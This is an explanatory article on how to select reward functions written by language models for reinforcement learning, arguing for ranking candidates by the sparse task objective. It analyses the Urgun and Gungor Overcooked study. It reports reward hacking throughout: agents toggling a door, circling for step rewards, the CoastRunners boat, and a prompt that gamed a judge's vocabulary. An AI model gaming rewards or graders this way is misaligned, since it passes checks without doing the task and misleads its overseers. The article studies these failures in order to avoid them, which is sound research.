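# Selecting language-model-written reward functions by the original task objective

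## Sparse objectives, shaping rewards and reward code written by language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and a piece of code called the reward function computes it. For most of the field's history, people have written reward functions by hand. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

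Researchers have since given part of this work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can also write code. The model usually writes several reward functions for the same task, and the researchers train an agent on each one and keep the function they judge best. They can judge the functions by the total reward each agent collects under the function that trained it, or by how well each agent does the task. These two measures can give very different results, even on a very small task.

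### A key, a door and a goal

Farama Foundation's *Door Key* is a simulated grid world in which researchers test learning algorithms. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and reach a green square. At each step it receives a view of the nearby squares and chooses one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle (which operates the door), and two that have no use here. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the green square or runs out of steps.

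The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent observes. Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. What the algorithm tries to raise is usually the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

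In *Door Key* a failed episode earns 0. A successful one earns 1 minus a deduction for time, 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), so an agent that finishes at step 30 of a possible 200 gets 0.865. It gets nothing for the key or the door. A reward of this kind, which the agent receives only when the task or some countable part of it succeeds, is a sparse reward. The sparse objective, $J$, is what a policy can expect to earn from it. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, write it as

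$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_{\text{sparse},t}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the expectation averages over the episodes that the policy produces. They train teams of agents in a cooking game, where the countable part of the task is a delivered dish.

The sparse reward in *Door Key* is faithful to the task, because an agent cannot earn it without reaching the goal, but it is hard to learn from. Until the first success, every episode returns zero, so the algorithm has no grounds for preferring one action to another. If the shortest solution takes twelve actions, an untrained agent that picks at random among seven actions produces that exact sequence about once in 14 billion attempts. Many longer routes also succeed, so the true odds are much better, but they shrink quickly as the grid grows. When the agent does succeed, the single number at the end does not show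 which of the preceding actions mattered, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Sparse rewards are even harder to learn from in robotics, because a walking machine or a robot hand chooses many joint movements every second, and random movements almost never add up to a step or a grasp. For this reason, *RF-Agent* (2026), a method for automated reward design, treats denser rewards as crucial in low-level control.

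### What shaping adds, and how it goes wrong

A shaping reward is extra reward for intermediate steps. In *Door Key* a designer might add 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.2 for opening the door. An agent that wanders about at random will pick up the key fairly often, long before it ever reaches the goal, and from then on the algorithm has something to work with. Urgun and Gungor use the common recipe, in which each agent trains on the sum

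$$\tilde r_t = r_{\text{sparse},t} + \lambda\, r_{\text{shape},t},$$

with $\lambda$ a fixed number that sets the weight of the shaping part. The total that an episode earns under such a sum is its shaped return.

Now suppose the designer's code gives 0.2 every time the door opens. The toggle action also closes the door, so an agent can collect this reward repeatedly. An agent that first opens the door at step 20, then closes and reopens it until the 200-step limit, collects a discounted shaped return of about 6.9 from the door alone. An agent that opens the door once and reaches the goal at step 30 collects about 0.8 from the door and the goal together. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more door rewards. A good learning algorithm will therefore learn to keep opening and closing the door, even though the total reward still includes the correctly written sparse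 reward.

Once someone notices the fault, it is easy to fix by rewarding only the first opening. The fault is harder to foresee in a task with dozens of variables. Shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are potential-based, meaning they are a discounted difference of some function of the state (DeepMind, 2020).

Outside machine learning, the same problem is called Goodhart's law, which says that once people aim at a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what it stood for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in training. At first the proxy and the true objective rise together, because most ways of scoring better are also ways of doing better. Stronger optimisation then pushes the policy into unusual behaviour, where the proxy keeps rising while the true objective stagnates or falls. This is proxy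 optimisation. Most of the literature calls it reward hacking, though some authors reserve that term for cases where the true objective falls.

The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the game's score, which they had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

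Anyone choosing among several trained boats by points would have picked this one. A count of finished races would have put it last.

### How a language model writes a reward function

Ma and colleagues describe the procedure that most later work follows. They give a language model (they used OpenAI's GPT-4) a short description of the task and the simulator's source code with any reward code removed. A script first cuts the source down to the parts that define the state and actions, which name the quantities the model can use, such as fingertip positions. The prompt adds only general advice on reward design and format. The model then writes a Python function that takes those quantities and returns a number.

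One of their printed examples is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In its revised form the function adds up three terms:

- 0.5 × a rotation term, which is 1 when the object has the target orientation and falls off exponentially with the mismatch;
- 0.3 × a distance term, which is larger the closer the nearest fingertip is to the object;
- minus 0.2 × a penalty on the object's spin once its speed passes a threshold of 0.5.

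This looks like sensible engineering, and the first two terms do roughly what hand-written ones would. The third is named "angular velocity penalty" in the code, but it discourages slow spinning and almost ignores fast spinning, the opposite of what the name suggests. The code computes the penalty as exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the speed rises. The agent loses about 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5. It is very hard to tell from reading the code whether this harms the trained hand, and it may not if the other two terms dominate. The practical way to find out is to train a policy on the function and watch how the policy behaves.

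Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, list cruder defects that are common in first drafts: invented variables, syntax errors and rewards that do not match the task. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete, but they concede that models can produce "plausible-sounding but incorrect or unsafe" rewards.

Drawing many drafts deals with the crude faults with fairly little effort. Each reward program being considered is a reward candidate, and the researchers choose from a candidate pool. Ma and colleagues draw 16 candidates at a time. Because the drafts are independent, the chance that all of them fail to run drops exponentially as their number grows. If half of all drafts crashed, all 16 would crash about once in 65,000 tries. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

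A reward program that runs without error can still train a useless policy, so Ma and colleagues train an agent on each working candidate, score the agents, and return the best candidate to the model with a summary of how its training went. The model then writes 16 new variations. They repeat this for five rounds, and on most of their tasks the final rewards outperform those written by human experts.

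The procedure thus runs a training loop inside a search loop. The training loop adjusts a policy to earn more of one given reward. The search loop writes, tests, selects and revises candidate rewards.

Earlier attempts lacked parts of this approach. According to Liu and colleagues, some queried a language model for a reward at every time step, which took a prohibitive amount of computation. Others generated reward code once and never revised it, or relied on people to watch the agent and comment. Most work since has changed how the search loop looks for new candidates. *RF-Agent* arranges them in a tree and selects which branch to extend. Liu and colleagues break rewards into modules and keep the useful ones from round to round.

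### The reward design problem

Every version of the search loop needs a definition of the best candidate, and the usual definition predates language models that write code. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked why animals find some things rewarding, such as play and exploration, that do not directly help them survive or reproduce. They treated evolution as a designer that picks a creature's reward function, and the creature as an agent that spends its life learning from that reward. Later authors call the formal version of this setup the reward design problem.

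It has four ingredients: an agent $A$ with a fixed way of learning, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function $F$ that gives a score to everything that happens in the agent's lifetime. A follow-up article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the best reward as

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

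For each candidate reward $r$, the agent learns from $r$ in many sampled environments $E$, and $F$ scores the history $h$ of what it did in each one. The chosen reward is the $r$ with the highest average score.

The formula uses the reward $r$ only to train the agent. The score comes from $F$, not from the amount of $r$ the agent collected. In *Door Key*, $F$ could be the sparse reward and $r$ any mixture of bonuses for keys and doors. The agent that keeps reopening the door would then have a shaped return of 6.9 but a fitness of zero, and its reward function would rank below any whose agent sometimes reaches the goal.

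Why train on anything other than $F$, if $F$ is what the designer cares about? Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, answer that real agents are limited. They have finite time and imperfect ways of learning, and such an agent may get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a somewhat different one. The definition costs nothing in the other direction. Singh and colleagues require the set $\mathcal{R}$ to include the reward that simply pays out fitness, so the true optimum can never be worse than that reward. (A search that misses the optimum comes with no such promise.)

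The first experiment by Singh and colleagues shows both the gain and the danger. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning one value to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

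Many of the reward functions produced fitter agents than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those that did penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only. Fitness peaked sharply near this difference of 0.04, so the size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Other reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that their agents were thirsty far less often but ate too little. These agents may have scored very well on their own reward, but counting their meals revealed the problem.

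Ma and colleagues apply almost the same definition to reward code. The set $\mathcal{R}$ becomes the programs a language model can write, and $F$ becomes the benchmark's own measure of the task, which is success or failure for their two-handed manipulation tasks. The original $F$ scores the whole lifetime, including early learning, whereas Ma and colleagues and Liu and colleagues score the policy that training produces. *LLM-ALSO* (2026), which studies cooperating agents, also separates training from evaluation. It uses the shaping reward only during training and reports every result using the environment's original reward.

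In this version, the designer can evaluate $F$ only by running a policy and observing its score. The designer must therefore train a policy with each new candidate reward before comparing that candidate with the others.

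## What it means to select by the sparse objective

Suppose a language model has written four reward candidates and researchers have trained a policy on each. They run every policy for 20 test episodes and record two totals per episode: what the policy earned from the original sparse reward, and what it earned from the program that trained it. Selecting by the sparse objective means keeping the candidate whose policy earned the most sparse reward on average, whatever it earned under its own program. In symbols,

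$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \hat J(\pi_p), \qquad \hat J(\pi_p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_{\text{sparse},t}^{(e)},$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the candidate pool, $\pi_p$ is the policy that training on candidate $p$ produced, and $n$ is the number of test episodes. The hat on $\hat J$ marks it as the task score, an estimate of $J$ from a limited number of runs. Nothing else enters the comparison. A candidate gets no credit for tidy code or a high shaped return, and neither can make up for a lower task score.

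The rival rule replaces $\hat J$ with the shaped return of $\pi_p$ under $p$. Both rules use the same programs, policies and test episodes, so neither needs extra training. Only the sparse rule applies the same measure to every candidate, because the rival rule scores each candidate by its own formula.

Researchers selected rewards by the sparse objective before language models wrote reward code. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a population of game-playing agents that each learned from an internal reward, because agents rewarded only for winning did not learn. The training system periodically estimated how likely one agent's team was to beat another's. If one agent was clearly weaker, the system replaced its policy and internal reward with copies of the stronger agent's, then varied the copied reward.

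In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal without hitting anything. Their reward had six terms, including distance to the goal, collisions and turning speed. They tried many sets of weights for these terms and kept the set with which the robot reached the goal most often. Then they froze that reward and searched for the best neural network size, this time comparing by shaped return. That was reasonable because all the networks were trained with the same reward, which had already been selected by the real objective.

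### Training, feedback and selection

A search loop uses information about reward and performance in three different places, and it is easy to run them together.

The training signal is the reward that the learning algorithm optimizes. It can be dense, lopsided or even unfaithful to the task, as long as the resulting policy does the task well. The thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' grid world was unfaithful to the task, but it still produced the fittest agents.

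Feedback is whatever the language model reads before it writes the next drafts. It can include error messages, training curves, descriptions of the agent's behaviour and the shaped return, which is informative when it appears next to the success rate. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives an example from a larger version of the key-and-door grid. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward while solving the task only about 5% of the time. When a diagnostic step in the search finds high reward with low success, it adds a warning to the next prompt.

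The selection score determines which candidate is kept. If the key-and-door search had selected by shaped return, the circling agent's high total would have counted in its favour.

Only the selection score has to be the sparse objective, because no later step can catch a mistake in selection. A bad training signal produces a policy that does the task poorly, and that policy gets a low task score. Misleading feedback produces bad drafts, but selection picks better ones if there are any. A mistake in selection also tends to spread, because most search loops put the winning program into the next prompt and ask the language model to improve on it.

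Published methods separate these uses. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces the BIRD benchmark, rewrites 14 reward-design methods in a common format that lists the feedback and the ranking signal separately. CARD shows the language model how well the last policy did the task but does not rank rewards, because it writes only one per round. RDA never uses the task score and relies instead on a model that takes images of the agent's behaviour as input.

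The same benchmark switched 30 design choices on and off across nine robot-control tasks, which gives some evidence on how much feedback matters. Giving the language model a summary of the results clearly helped, as did showing it the last four turns of the exchange. Adding the numerical score to the prompt showed no clear benefit, nor did adding a breakdown by reward component.

### The search by Urgun and Gungor

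In their March 2026 study, Urgun and Gungor call their approach "objective-grounded" and say they promote candidates by the sparse objective rather than the shaped return, "thereby preventing proxy optimization". They test it in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook and deliver soups. Each agent can move in four directions, stay put or interact with an object. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the team earns 20 points for each soup delivered and nothing for the actions that lead up to it.

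The experiments use four kitchen layouts. In Cramped Room the agents share a small space and get in each other's way. Forced Coordination separates them, so they can make soup only by passing things across. Coordination Ring is a circular corridor where badly timed movements cause a deadlock. In Asymmetric Advantages each agent has easier access to different parts of the kitchen, which favours a division of labour.

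At every step, the reward program reads features describing the kitchen, the two agents' actions and the events the simulator has logged. It returns a separate number for each agent, which becomes the shaping part of that agent's training reward. Both agents get the same sparse reward, but the shaping part can differ, so a program can reward one agent for fetching ingredients and the other for tending the pot. The program also takes the sparse reward as an input, so it can amplify or partly cancel it. Urgun and Gungor do not give $\lambda$, the weight on the shaping part, so the size of the shaping relative to a 20-point soup is unknown.

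Before training, each program must pass what Urgun and Gungor call a validity envelope. The program must accept and return data in the right form, give the same output for the same input, and keep working when some of the simulator's log entries are missing. The envelope also clips the outputs to a fixed range. If a program crashes, the language model receives the error and gets a limited number of attempts to repair the program.

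These checks catch broken programs, and clipping prevents a single very large reward from outweighing the rest. The checks and clipping do much less to prevent proxy optimisation, although Urgun and Gungor describe the envelope as protection against it. With $\lambda = 1$, a bonus clipped at 1 point per step can still add up to 200 points in an episode, as much as ten soups are worth.

**Training.** Every valid candidate trains a new pair of agents with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). MAPPO makes an action more likely after it turns out better than expected, and limits how far any one update can change the policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected outcome. It receives information about the whole kitchen during training, while the agents act only on their own observations. All candidates use the same settings, including a discount factor of 0.99 and small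 networks with two layers of 64 units.

Each pair of agents starts untrained. This makes the comparison fairer, because if agents inherited skills from an earlier round, part of their score would come from those skills rather than from training on the new reward. Some other methods, including RDA, start from the best earlier policy despite this drawback.

After training, Urgun and Gungor run the agents and score them only by the sparse reward. In each generation, they select the candidate with the highest score and use its program in the prompts for the next generation. The search returns the best candidate from the whole archive, so a worse second generation doesn't replace a good candidate from the first.

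### Diagnostics that inform revision

The language model also gets three measurements of how the agents behaved and how the program rewarded them. Urgun and Gungor define these measurements for any number of agents, but they are simple with two.

Payoff imbalance compares the discounted shaping rewards $S_1$ and $S_2$ that the agents collected over an episode:

$$\Delta = \frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2| + \varepsilon},$$

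where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one agent collects 30 and the other 10, the imbalance is 0.5. It is 0 when they collect equal amounts and close to 1 when one of them gets everything.

Incentive alignment is the correlation between the two agents' shaping rewards from step to step. A value near 1 means the program tends to reward both at the same moments, and a negative value means one tends to gain when the other loses.

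Action coupling measures how closely the agents' actions $A_1$ and $A_2$ depend on each other:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(A_1; A_2)}{\sqrt{H(A_1)\,H(A_2)}}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of an agent's actions, which is higher when they are less predictable. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. The ratio is 0 for agents that act independently and 1 when each agent's action determines the other's.

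These numbers should not be used to select a program, because a program can score well on them while rewarding behavior that never completes the task. For example, a program that gives both agents one point whenever either of them picks something up has a payoff imbalance of 0 and an incentive alignment of 1, the best possible values. Two agents could earn a high reward from it by repeatedly picking up and putting down the same onion, without delivering any soup. If they fell into a common rhythm, their action coupling would be high as well.

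The diagnostics make more sense as feedback to the language model. In Forced Coordination, for example, a high imbalance can indicate that only one of the two agents is getting useful guidance. Urgun and Gungor report that the imbalance there fell substantially between generations, while action coupling rose in all four layouts and incentive alignment rose in the three other than Forced Coordination. They computed these changes only from candidates above a minimum sparse return, so the trends describe only the more successful rewards. They also ran no search without the diagnostics, so a second batch of drafts might have improved just as much if the language model had seen only the task scores.

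### Results

In each layout, the language model wrote only two generations of four candidate reward functions, and agents trained on each one for 21 iterations. The baseline is a pair of agents trained on the sparse reward alone. Each cell below gives results for the baseline, the first-generation winner and the second-generation winner, in that order. The ± figures are standard deviations across test episodes.

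| Layout | Soups delivered per episode | Sparse return | Invalid deliveries per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 → 9.00 → 9.40 | 148 ± 39 → 180 ± 25 → 188 ± 10 | 1.15 → 0.25 → 0.75 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 → 2.75 → 5.15 | 32 ± 14 → 55 ± 26 → 103 ± 29 | 0.80 → 1.25 → 0.30 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 → 5.10 → 7.65 | 13 ± 5 → 102 ± 28 → 153 ± 24 | 11.30 → 3.50 → 0.85 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 → 16.10 → 19.05 | 231 ± 38 → 322 ± 36 → 381 ± 25 | 6.15 → 3.45 → 1.55 |

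The sparse return rises at every step in every layout. The relative gain is largest where sparse training made little progress, as in Coordination Ring, where the baseline's learning curve stays almost flat. In Cramped Room, where the baseline already delivers seven soups, the second-generation winner improves on it by about a quarter and reaches the baseline's final level in roughly half the training.

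One entry in the table must be wrong. Each soup earns 20 points, so the return should equal 20 times the number of soups, and in eleven of the twelve cases it does so exactly. The exception is the Coordination Ring baseline, where 0.15 soups should give a return of 3, not 13. The 0.15 is most likely a misprint for 0.65, since the study's text describes the improvement there as nearly 12-fold, which fits the returns (153 ÷ 13) but not the printed deliveries (7.65 ÷ 0.15 is 51). The spread of ±5 doesn't fit either, because episodes that earn multiples of 20 and average 13 must have a standard deviation of at least 9.5. The conclusion for that layout still holds, since the later winners are far ahead whichever figure is correct.

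The same arithmetic shows that the published returns are undiscounted sums. Urgun and Gungor define $J$ with discounting, under which a soup delivered at step 100 would count for about 7 points instead of 20. They do not state which version they used to rank the candidates. The two versions would usually give the same ranking, though discounting favours a team that delivers early.

### What the gains support

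The results are good evidence that shaping rewards written by a language model, together with a short search, can beat training on the sparse reward alone. They are much weaker evidence for the selection rule, because Urgun and Gungor did not run a search that keeps the candidate with the highest shaped return for comparison. That search might have picked the same programs in some layouts. Their claim that the rule prevents proxy optimisation therefore rests on reasoning rather than a measured difference.

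The baseline also doesn't show how much the language model contributed. Urgun and Gungor promise a comparison with manually engineered rewards in their introduction, but their results include only the benchmark's sparse reward as a baseline. A few hand-written bonuses for filling the pot and picking up a plate might have closed much of the gap. *LLM-ALSO* uses more informative baselines for a similar problem, in which agents must gather food together. It compares its method with sparse training, a fixed shaping reward, and a reward configuration that a language model chose once and never revised.

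Luck may also explain some of the differences in results. The ± figures measure how much results vary between test episodes, not how much they would vary if the same reward trained a fresh pair of agents. Reinforcement learning runs often differ a good deal only because of their random starting point, and Urgun and Gungor do not report repeated training runs. Each generation's figure is also the best of up to four candidates. If the baseline was a single run and the shaping had no effect, the best of four runs would still beat it four times out of five.

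Luck of this kind can't plausibly explain a rise from 13 to 153, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. Urgun and Gungor do not give the number of test episodes, but all 24 delivery averages in their table are multiples of 0.05, which suggests 20 episodes. If so, the rise from 180 to 188 in Cramped Room would be only about 1.3 standard errors, too little to show that the second-generation reward is better.

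The short training runs are another reason for caution. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *RHyVE* that rankings of reward candidates are unreliable while the policy is still weak, and 21 iterations may not be enough to get the policy trained on every candidate past that stage.

### Has anyone compared the two rules?

A direct comparison would pick one winner by task score and another by shaped return from the same candidate pool, then measure how well each does the task. No published study appears to have done this.

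A study comparing the two selection rules would need to test their winners on fresh episodes, and preferably with fresh training runs. On the episodes used for selection, the sparse rule could never score lower, because it picks the highest task score by definition. The interesting results would be how often the rules pick different reward functions, and how much task performance is lost when they do.

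Most researchers have varied the search method and kept the score fixed. In *ORSO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) define the value of a shaping reward as the task reward earned by a policy trained on it, and study how to divide training time among the candidates. They compare their method with the unshaped task reward, human-written rewards, and giving every candidate equal time. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) likewise compares search methods that differ in how they choose and expand past candidates.

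*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* comes closer than any other study, but none of its 14 methods ranks candidates by their own return. Eight rank by the benchmark's measure of the task, two by a model's judgement, and one, the exhaustive search of Singh and colleagues, by fitness. Of the remaining three, two don't rank candidates and one doesn't train a policy.

Two of the benchmark's experiments change the ranking signal. Performance clearly improved when the researchers scored candidates by task success, as it did for only four of the 30 design choices they tried. They do not say which score task success replaced, but judging by the three methods they modified, it was probably the return under the environment's hand-written reward or a model's rating of the behaviour.

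The other experiment compared two search methods that differed only in how they ranked candidates. ERA-S used the environment's hand-written reward, or a success flag in the one suite of tasks that has one, and ERA-U used a rating from a model that watches the agent. Among all the methods tested on 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. Excluding one task that every method solved, ERA-S had the highest average on nine tasks and ERA-U on three. This suggests that a score closer to the task helps, but ERA-S also had an advantage because its selection score was close to the final measure, and identical to it on the tasks with a success flag.

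Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) compared two selection scores in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*. They searched over the weights of reward terms for four simulated walking and standing tasks, training up to 1,000 agents per search. In one set of searches, they selected by a simple objective, either the distance travelled or the height reached. In the other, they selected by the standard return, a hand-tuned combination of terms for speed, effort, impact and staying alive. They then evaluated the winners from each set by both scores.

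Selecting by the task objective and selecting by standard return gave about equal results on most tasks. On the hardest task, making a humanoid run, the agents selected by distance travelled farther than those selected by standard return under both learning algorithms that Faust and colleagues tried. The results were less favorable to the simple objective on the task of standing up. The agent selected by height rose steadily to just above a kneeling position, while the one selected by standard return stood up fully but then kept falling and getting up again.

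The standard return in that experiment applied the same formula to every candidate, so neither score was a candidate's own shaped return. The simple objective wasn't sparse either, because few agents ever reach a standing height of about 1.4 metres and Faust and colleagues therefore gave credit for every bit of height. They showed that a simple measure of the task can replace a carefully tuned one for selection, usually without worse results.

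A candidate's own return has proved useful in one case, choosing among versions of a policy saved during training. Researchers often save several versions because a policy can get worse late in training. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeping the version with the highest return under its own reward was another of the four choices that clearly helped. All the versions come from one training run on one reward, so their returns are at least comparable, as they were for the neural networks of Chiang and colleagues.

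Choosing between versions of a policy by the reward it was trained on can fail if the reward is bad enough. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run in which the agent received its estimated progress directly as reward. The success rate rose and then declined, while the reward per episode kept increasing. Choosing by reward would have favoured a late version of the policy, from after the success rate had dropped.

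The missing comparison could be made for the first round of each search without new training runs. BIRD paused most of its training runs at up to 20 points, and each time recorded the candidate's own return, the return under the environment's reward, and the benchmark score. Those records would show which first-round candidate the shaped return would have chosen and how well its policy did the task. Later rounds would need new runs, because a different winner would have led the language model to write different rewards.

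## Why the choice of selection score matters

Until someone runs that comparison, the case for selecting by the sparse objective rests mainly on an argument with four premises:

1. Selection is itself a form of optimisation. Keeping the highest-scoring candidate in a pool favours whatever raises the score, including the score's mistakes.
2. An agent's shaped return can rise while its success at the task stays flat or falls.
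3. The shaped returns of different programs are not on one scale, because each program sets its own units and its own list of things to reward.
4. The sparse objective is the same for every candidate, and no candidate's code can rewrite it.

If these assumptions hold, selecting by shaped return can favour a reward program merely because its rewards are large, a bias that selecting by the sparse objective avoids. This doesn't show that selecting by the sparse objective prevents proxy optimisation, because the winning program's agent was still trained on that program's own reward.

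### Two candidates, two winners

A hypothetical pool for the key-and-door grid contains two reward programs. Reaching the goal earns a sparse reward of 1, and for simplicity there is no discounting or time penalty. Candidate A adds 0.02 for every forward step. Candidate B adds 0.2 the first time the agent picks up the key and another 0.2 the first time it opens the door.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
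|---|---|---|
| What the trained agent does | takes 500 forward steps per episode | always gets the key and opens the door |
| Shaping reward collected | 500 × 0.02 = 10 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Success rate, which equals the sparse return | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Shaped return | 10.05 | 1.35 |

Selection by shaped return picks A by a wide margin, and selection by the sparse objective picks B.

The shaped returns depend on reward magnitudes that the language model chose freely. If it had written 6 instead of 0.2 for each of B's bonuses, B's shaped return would be 12.95 and B would win. The agent's optimal policy would not change, because the agent has to go through the key and the door to reach the goal anyway. More generally, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) notes that multiplying an entire reward function by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy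 unchanged. Doing so also multiplies the shaped return by that constant. In a search loop, the language model could most easily raise the shaped return by writing larger numbers.

Dividing each shaped return by the maximum its program allows does not reliably fix the comparison. Suppose an episode has room for 500 forward steps. The maximum is then 11 for program A, reached by an agent that keeps walking and enters the goal at the very end, and 1.4 for program B. The adjusted scores are 0.91 for A and 0.96 for B, which is the right order. But if A gave 0.1 per step instead of 0.02, its agent would receive 50.05 out of a possible 51, or 0.98, and A would rank first again. The adjusted score measures how fully an agent has satisfied its own program, not how well it has done the task. It also requires knowing the maximum, which is easy to work out for two bonuses but very hard for a robot hand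 with several interacting reward terms.

Candidate A copies its step reward from the real program whose agent walked in circles in DoorKey-8×8, an eight-by-eight version of the grid. Discounting makes this behaviour unsurprising. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* used a discount factor of 0.99, so an endless stream of 0.02 per step is worth 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2. Reaching the goal is worth at most 1 and ends the episode. Even if a quarter of the agent's actions are turns, which earn nothing, circling is worth about 1.5, so an agent right next to the goal would still get a higher return by circling than by reaching it.

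In the study, this fault is called reward flooding, which means that small, continual rewards outweigh the signal from finishing the task. The circling agent succeeded about 5% of the time, barely more than the 2.3% that agents reached without shaping, so its high total was almost entirely an artefact of the program.

The study's warning about high reward with low success appears when the average shaped return exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The 0.5 threshold is absolute, so whether a return exceeds it depends on the reward's scale. If the whole reward were 30 times smaller, candidate A's agent would have the same incentive to circle, but its shaped return of about 0.34 would not trigger the warning. The success rate is therefore the more useful part of this check.

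### Selection pressure on a flawed score

Selection doesn't adjust an agent's policy, so it can look harmless compared with training. A small calculation by Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows how much damage it can do with nothing but repeated draws and a flawed score. An imaginary system produces one of five outputs:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy score |
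|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is quite good. It ranks the three common outputs correctly and errs only on d and e, which together make up 4% of draws. A single draw has an average true reward of 0.3085.

Now draw $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let $F_i$ be the probability that one draw scores no higher than output $i$. The winner is output $i$ when all $n$ draws score no higher than $i$ but not all of them score lower, so its probability is

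$$q_n(i) = F_i^{\,n} - F_{i-1}^{\,n}.$$

Averaging the rewards with these probabilities gives the following, with selection on the true reward for comparison:

| Draws | Proxy score of the winner | True reward, selecting by proxy | True reward, selecting by true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
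| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Selecting by proxy score more than doubles the true reward at first, because most of the candidates it rejects are bad. The true reward peaks at about 0.68 with eight draws. With more draws, the pool is increasingly likely to contain a d or an e, and the rule picks one whenever it is present. The true reward then falls towards 0.10 while the proxy score keeps rising, so someone watching only the proxy would not notice the decline.

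In reward design, each draw corresponds to a written program and the agent it trained. Pools of 4 or 16 would sit near the peak of this table, but whether searches of that size are safe depends on how common the errors are. Wahi also tries a second proxy whose largest mistake is on the most common output, a, which it scores at 0.90 although a is worthless. With that proxy the true reward falls from the start, to about 0.18 with two draws and 0.05 with four. A candidate pool in which half the programs give the agent excessive step rewards would resemble this second case, and a larger pool would make it more certain that the search selects the worst of them.

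The calculation uses chosen numbers for illustration, so it doesn't show how often real pools behave like either proxy. It also understates one difficulty, because it scores all outputs with the same proxy, whereas selection by shaped return scores each candidate with its own. Wahi cites one observed case in which a search over written text raised a score without improving performance on the task. A revised prompt raised the pass rate on one measure of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary that the judge preferred, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

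An inaccurate proxy can still rank candidates correctly. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant always does, however large the constant is. Errors that differ between candidates can make the ranking wrong, and shaping rewards differ between candidates by design.

### A modest guarantee

The task score is only an estimate, but a bound on its errors carries over to the winner. Suppose every candidate's task score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true sparse objective. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest task score and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

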